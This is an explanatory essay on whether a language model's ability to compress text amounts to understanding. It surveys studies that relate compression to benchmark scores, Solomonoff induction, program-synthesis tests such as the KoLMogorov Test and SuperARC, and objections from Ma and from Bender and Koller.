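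Suppose, again with invented figures, that the text has 10 billion tokens and takes up 40 gigabytes, and that the loss averages 4 bits per token over the whole of training but ends at 3. Alice sends 4 bits per token, or 5 gigabytes in all. If she had trained a 7-billion-parameter model first and sent its weights, she would have needed 14 gigabytes for the weights and 3.75 for the text. Training in step with Bob uses 1.25 gigabytes more than encoding the text at the final loss, because their models are still learning as she sends it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this excess as an estimate of the description length of the final model, and here it is less than a tenth of the size of the weights.

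The saving can be large on small datasets. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which the receiver already has the pictures and needs only the labels. Training in step encoded the labels in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original size, and the resulting network classified 99.5% of new digits correctly. Writing out the weights of such a network would take far more than 4,100 bits.

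The loss on every batch adds to the code length, so the code length depends on how fast a model learns as well as on its final loss. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) therefore relates the compression ratio to the area under the loss curve. If two models end with the same loss on the same data, the one whose loss fell sooner has compressed the data better.

For a large language model, Bob would have to repeat the entire training run to read the text, and a small numerical difference from Alice's run could garble everything he decodes after it. Delétang and colleagues didn't use the method because it takes so much computation, though others have built working compressors this way with smaller networks. When AI companies train a model, they compute the loss, which measures how long the code would have been, and keep the weights, but they don't write out the code. Anyone with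 the code and the training program could recover every word of the training text, but the weights alone aren't enough.

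## Whether compressing well amounts to understanding

Li Wei also claims that compression amounts to understanding. This could mean that models that compress text better tend to be more capable, that learning to compress makes them capable, or that understanding is nothing more than compressing well. A correlation between compression and test scores supports the first and weakest reading but doesn't settle the other two.

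### Compression and test scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, looked for that correlation in 31 public language models. They measured intelligence by average score on 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character on roughly 100 million characters each of web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would put every model exactly on a straight line. Predictions from the fitted line were typically off by about 3 percentage points.

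However, the correlation was much weaker when the compressed text didn't match the subject of the test, as when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics results because these had apparently been trained on some of the benchmark questions and scored better than their compression predicted.

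Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison with newer models that specialize in programming. At first, they found no clear correlation on the Python benchmarks from the earlier study. They then trained each model briefly to answer in a standard format and added other programming languages and tasks, such as repairing and explaining code. Bits per character now had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, so saving a given number of bits multiplies the score by a constant factor instead of adding a constant number of points. They chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fit the data, so the shape of the relationship is less certain than its direction.

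Neither study shows that better compression causes higher scores. A larger model trained on more and better text will usually compress better and score higher. We could also shorten a model's encoding of the web by attaching a huge table of telephone numbers, without improving its algebra. The experiments with image GPT and the Amazon reviews are better evidence that compression causes other abilities, because those networks were trained only to predict. They show that learning to compress can produce such abilities, but not that every improvement in compression does.

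Two Chinese authors have defended this causal reading. Zhang Junlin, of the social network Weibo, argued in an essay on next-token prediction that the world leaves traces in text, and that a model trained to predict the text forms a kind of reflection of that world in its parameters. The linguist Yuan Yulin agreed in a 2025 article. Zhang proposes a mechanism for the correlation, but experiments on particular networks are needed to show whether they contain such a reflection.

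### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

A more ambitious argument is that language models approximate the best possible way of predicting anything. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence x by considering every program whose output begins with x and giving a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ. The total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

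Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits that continues with a 0 and one of 15 bits that continues with a 1. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the method predicts a 0 with a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If a program can simulate the source of the data, the total squared error of these predictions stays finite however long the sequence gets, although M, like K, is uncomputable.

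Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesized that transformers come closer to this ideal than any other existing method, and discussed evidence for and against. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, went further and offered a proof. They build programs from a text's compressed file, the number of tokens to decode and a random seed for continuing the text. Solomonoff's sum includes all of these programs, so their combined weight, M̄(x), is at most M(x). Training shortens the compressed file and so raises M̄(x). They show that predicting with M̄ instead of M gives approximately the model's own next-token probabilities.

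The proof relies on strong assumptions. Wan and Mei build the model's weights into the universal machine that runs the programs, so the weights don't count toward program length. This is legitimate, because M always depends on the choice of machine, but for a model with 14 gigabytes of weights it leaves 112 billion bits out of the program length. The proof also assumes that the model is well trained and the context is long.

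Above all, they need M̄ to be close to M. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a lower bound can rise without coming close to the quantity it bounds. For the first million binary digits of π, a predictor based on digit frequencies gives an M̄ of about 2^−1,000,000, while a single 1,000-bit program that prints them would contribute 2^−1,000 to M. Wan and Mei's construction works for that predictor too. It shows that a nearly ideal compressor would predict much as Solomonoff's method does, but we would need separate evidence that language models are nearly ideal.

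Wan and Mei put ten worked examples into a model's prompt and found that the examples it had difficulty with improved its classifications more than easy ones did. This held in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.1 and 13.5 percentage points. But the result doesn't establish a link to Solomonoff's theory, because one could expect hard examples to be more informative without accepting that theory.

Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared them with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that mixes several methods and gives this code a weight of 10% needs at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits more than the code on any sequence. After 24 digits, on the sequence where each model did worst, the best model needed 4.5 bits more than the code, the median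 model 36.5 more and the worst 128 more.

A mixture that gave the simple code less than 10% could have a larger limit, so the more important question is whether the gap stops growing. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, but kept growing for three others. This is fairly good evidence that some language models lack Solomonoff's guarantee on such sequences. The test was narrow, though, because the researchers allowed only three digits as answers and rescaled the probabilities, which for one model meant discarding up to 83% of the probability it had assigned.

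### Finding the program

A model can predict a sequence well without stating the rule behind it. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to write the shortest Python program that outputs a given sequence. They took 128-byte sequences from a megabyte each of text, DNA and audio in several formats. They also made synthetic sequences using simple operations such as counting up in steps, reversing a list and interleaving two lists.

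GPT-4o's programs reproduced 54% of the text sequences, 50% of the DNA and 45% of the synthetic sequences. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the figures were 6.5%, 25% and 33%. On average, the correct programs took more space than a gzip file of the same data. In a sample of the correct programs for real data, more than 95% just wrote out the sequence.

The failures on real data are hard to interpret, because there may be no program much shorter than 128 bytes for a snippet of speech, in which case spelling it out is the right answer. The synthetic results are more informative, because the researchers knew a program for each sequence and GPT-4o still got more than half of the sequences wrong. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million synthetic examples. It solved 92.5% of the synthetic sequences, with programs 56% as long as the gzip files, but it solved almost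 none of the real ones.

A newer model does much better at a related task. In *The Case for Synthesized Data Compression*, Iachnyk, Stoian and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a separate compressor for each dataset, and included the decompression program in the compressed size. On system logs, Python code, reviews and database queries, its most compact compressors achieved compression factors 8% to 87% higher than the best standard program. In a column of identifiers that looked different from row to row, the model found that the first part increased in regular steps, so the compressor had to store only a step count and a few other bits for each row.

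Astra worked on files of 19 to 100 megabytes and could test and revise its code, so its result isn't a score on the KoLMogorov Test. But it means that we can't infer from GPT-4o's results what language models in general can find.

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) reports the harshest scores. The researchers asked models for formulas that reproduce 100 short binary sequences. A correct formula gets full weight if it captures a pattern, a tenth if it lists the positions of the 1s, and a hundredth if it just prints the sequence. The score also depends on how compact the formula is. GPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, with 0.042 out of 1, and it listed positions every time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0 because all their formulas were wrong. The researchers' own method gets a perfect score by design.

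I̶t̶ is difficult to read these numbers as a measure of intelligence.

Several older models reproduced every sequence by printing it. GPT-5.2 can surely print a short string, so its score of zero probably reflects the kind of formula it attempted. Printing is also the best program for a short sequence with no pattern, yet it receives almost no credit. Kolmogorov complexity depends heavily on the programming language when the data are this short.

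Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that compression is a kind of comprehension. They argue that an agent able to find a short model that reproduces some phenomena and predicts their future must comprehend them at some level. But they object that language models find statistical regularities instead of such models. If they are right, language models understand less than Li Wei supposes, but compression is still linked to understanding.

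### Objections to the link itself

The simplest objection is that gzip shrinks Wikipedia to about a third of its size and understands none of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), which defends understanding as predictive compression, answers that even ordinary file compression is sensitive to some structure, and that what matters is the predictive power gained from it. It also grants that compression alone does not fully determine what is understood. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the simple claim that compressing well is the same as understanding. We would also have to know which structure a compressor uses, and we can't learn that from a code length.

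*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares the concepts of language models with those of people, using classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The data include how typical of its category each item seems to people, who consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The models' groupings broadly matched the human categories but captured typicality poorly. The models were still more efficient than people on the study's measure, which balances the compactness of a set of categories against the detail lost within them. If efficient compression amounted to understanding, the models would understand these categories better than people do, despite capturing typicality poorly.

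In the study's example of what people do instead, someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids". That phrase keeps what matters to a parent, but it may not save the most bits. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction or reasoning. They also measured lossy groupings inside the models, so the result bears only indirectly on lossless compression of text.

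Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong, holds that compression is a means for intelligence, whose goal is an organized, usable model of the world. Ma and colleagues have trained networks to maximize "rate reduction", the code length of all the data encoded together minus the code length when each class is encoded separately. Maximizing this difference makes each class compact and keeps the classes apart. A network trained only to minimize the length of its internal representation could map every picture to the same point.

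A defender of Sutskever's theory can reply that a lossless compressor can't do this, because it has to restore every picture. The goal can also enter the theory through Y, the task data. But somebody has to choose Y, and Ma seems to be right that the theory of compression doesn't determine which tasks are worth doing.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more radical objection in 2020. They imagined two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph, and a very clever octopus that taps the cable. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing the things they write about, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to fend it off with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker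 intends to communicate with them, and conclude that nobody can learn it from the form of the words alone.

The best reply is that text contains more information about the world than the story suggests. The islanders may never have mentioned bears, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about bears, sticks and injuries, and can give sensible advice. An octopus with its own experience of objects might also match patterns in the messages to patterns in that experience, as with Sutskever's cipher, without ever seeing a message paired with what it describes.

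But an octopus with no such experience has nothing to match them to, so under Bender and Koller's definition it still wouldn't understand meaning, however good its advice became. Some philosophers think much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and the inferences it allows, which a model could learn from text. Better compression can't show which definition is right.

### Sutskever's later statements

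Sutskever has since become less optimistic about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pre-training as people then knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but later does less well than a talented student who practises for 100 hours.

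The 2024 statement fits the 2023 theory, which does not guarantee how much information the unlabelled data contain. If a learner already has low regret and the data stop growing, it can't improve much without a new source of information.

The 2025 statement is harder to reconcile with what Sutskever said in 2023. People may simply start with more information, from evolution and from their senses. But Sutskever noted that people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution can hardly have prepared them for those. This suggests that people have a better way of learning, and therefore that present training methods have high regret. That would weaken the suggestion that large networks trained by gradient descent come close to the Kolmogorov compressor, but it would not affect the mathematics of joint compression.

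### Why the models of 2026 don't settle it

The abilities of current models don't refute the objections, because these models don't learn only by predicting text. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes well-graded attempts more likely. A proof or program that earns a good grade may never have appeared in any text. So when GPT-6 Astra writes a good compressor, we can't tell how much of that skill comes from next-token prediction.

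Fine-tuning can make a model worse at compressing ordinary text while making it better at answering questions. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have only been pre-trained, because fine-tuned models no longer predict arbitrary text well enough to serve as general compressors.

Someone on Li Wei's side could reply that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pre-training has already created. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information per attempt, whereas a long document can carry thousands. But a small amount of information can still matter, since a few bits can select a good method from many bad ones.

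Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be more informative. Zenil and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of two models on their digit sequences and found little difference in how the versions' losses depended on the length of the underlying program. Predicting these sequences is a small part of what such models can do. Outside researchers usually can't make the comparison on the strongest models, where it would be most useful, because companies seldom release the base versions.
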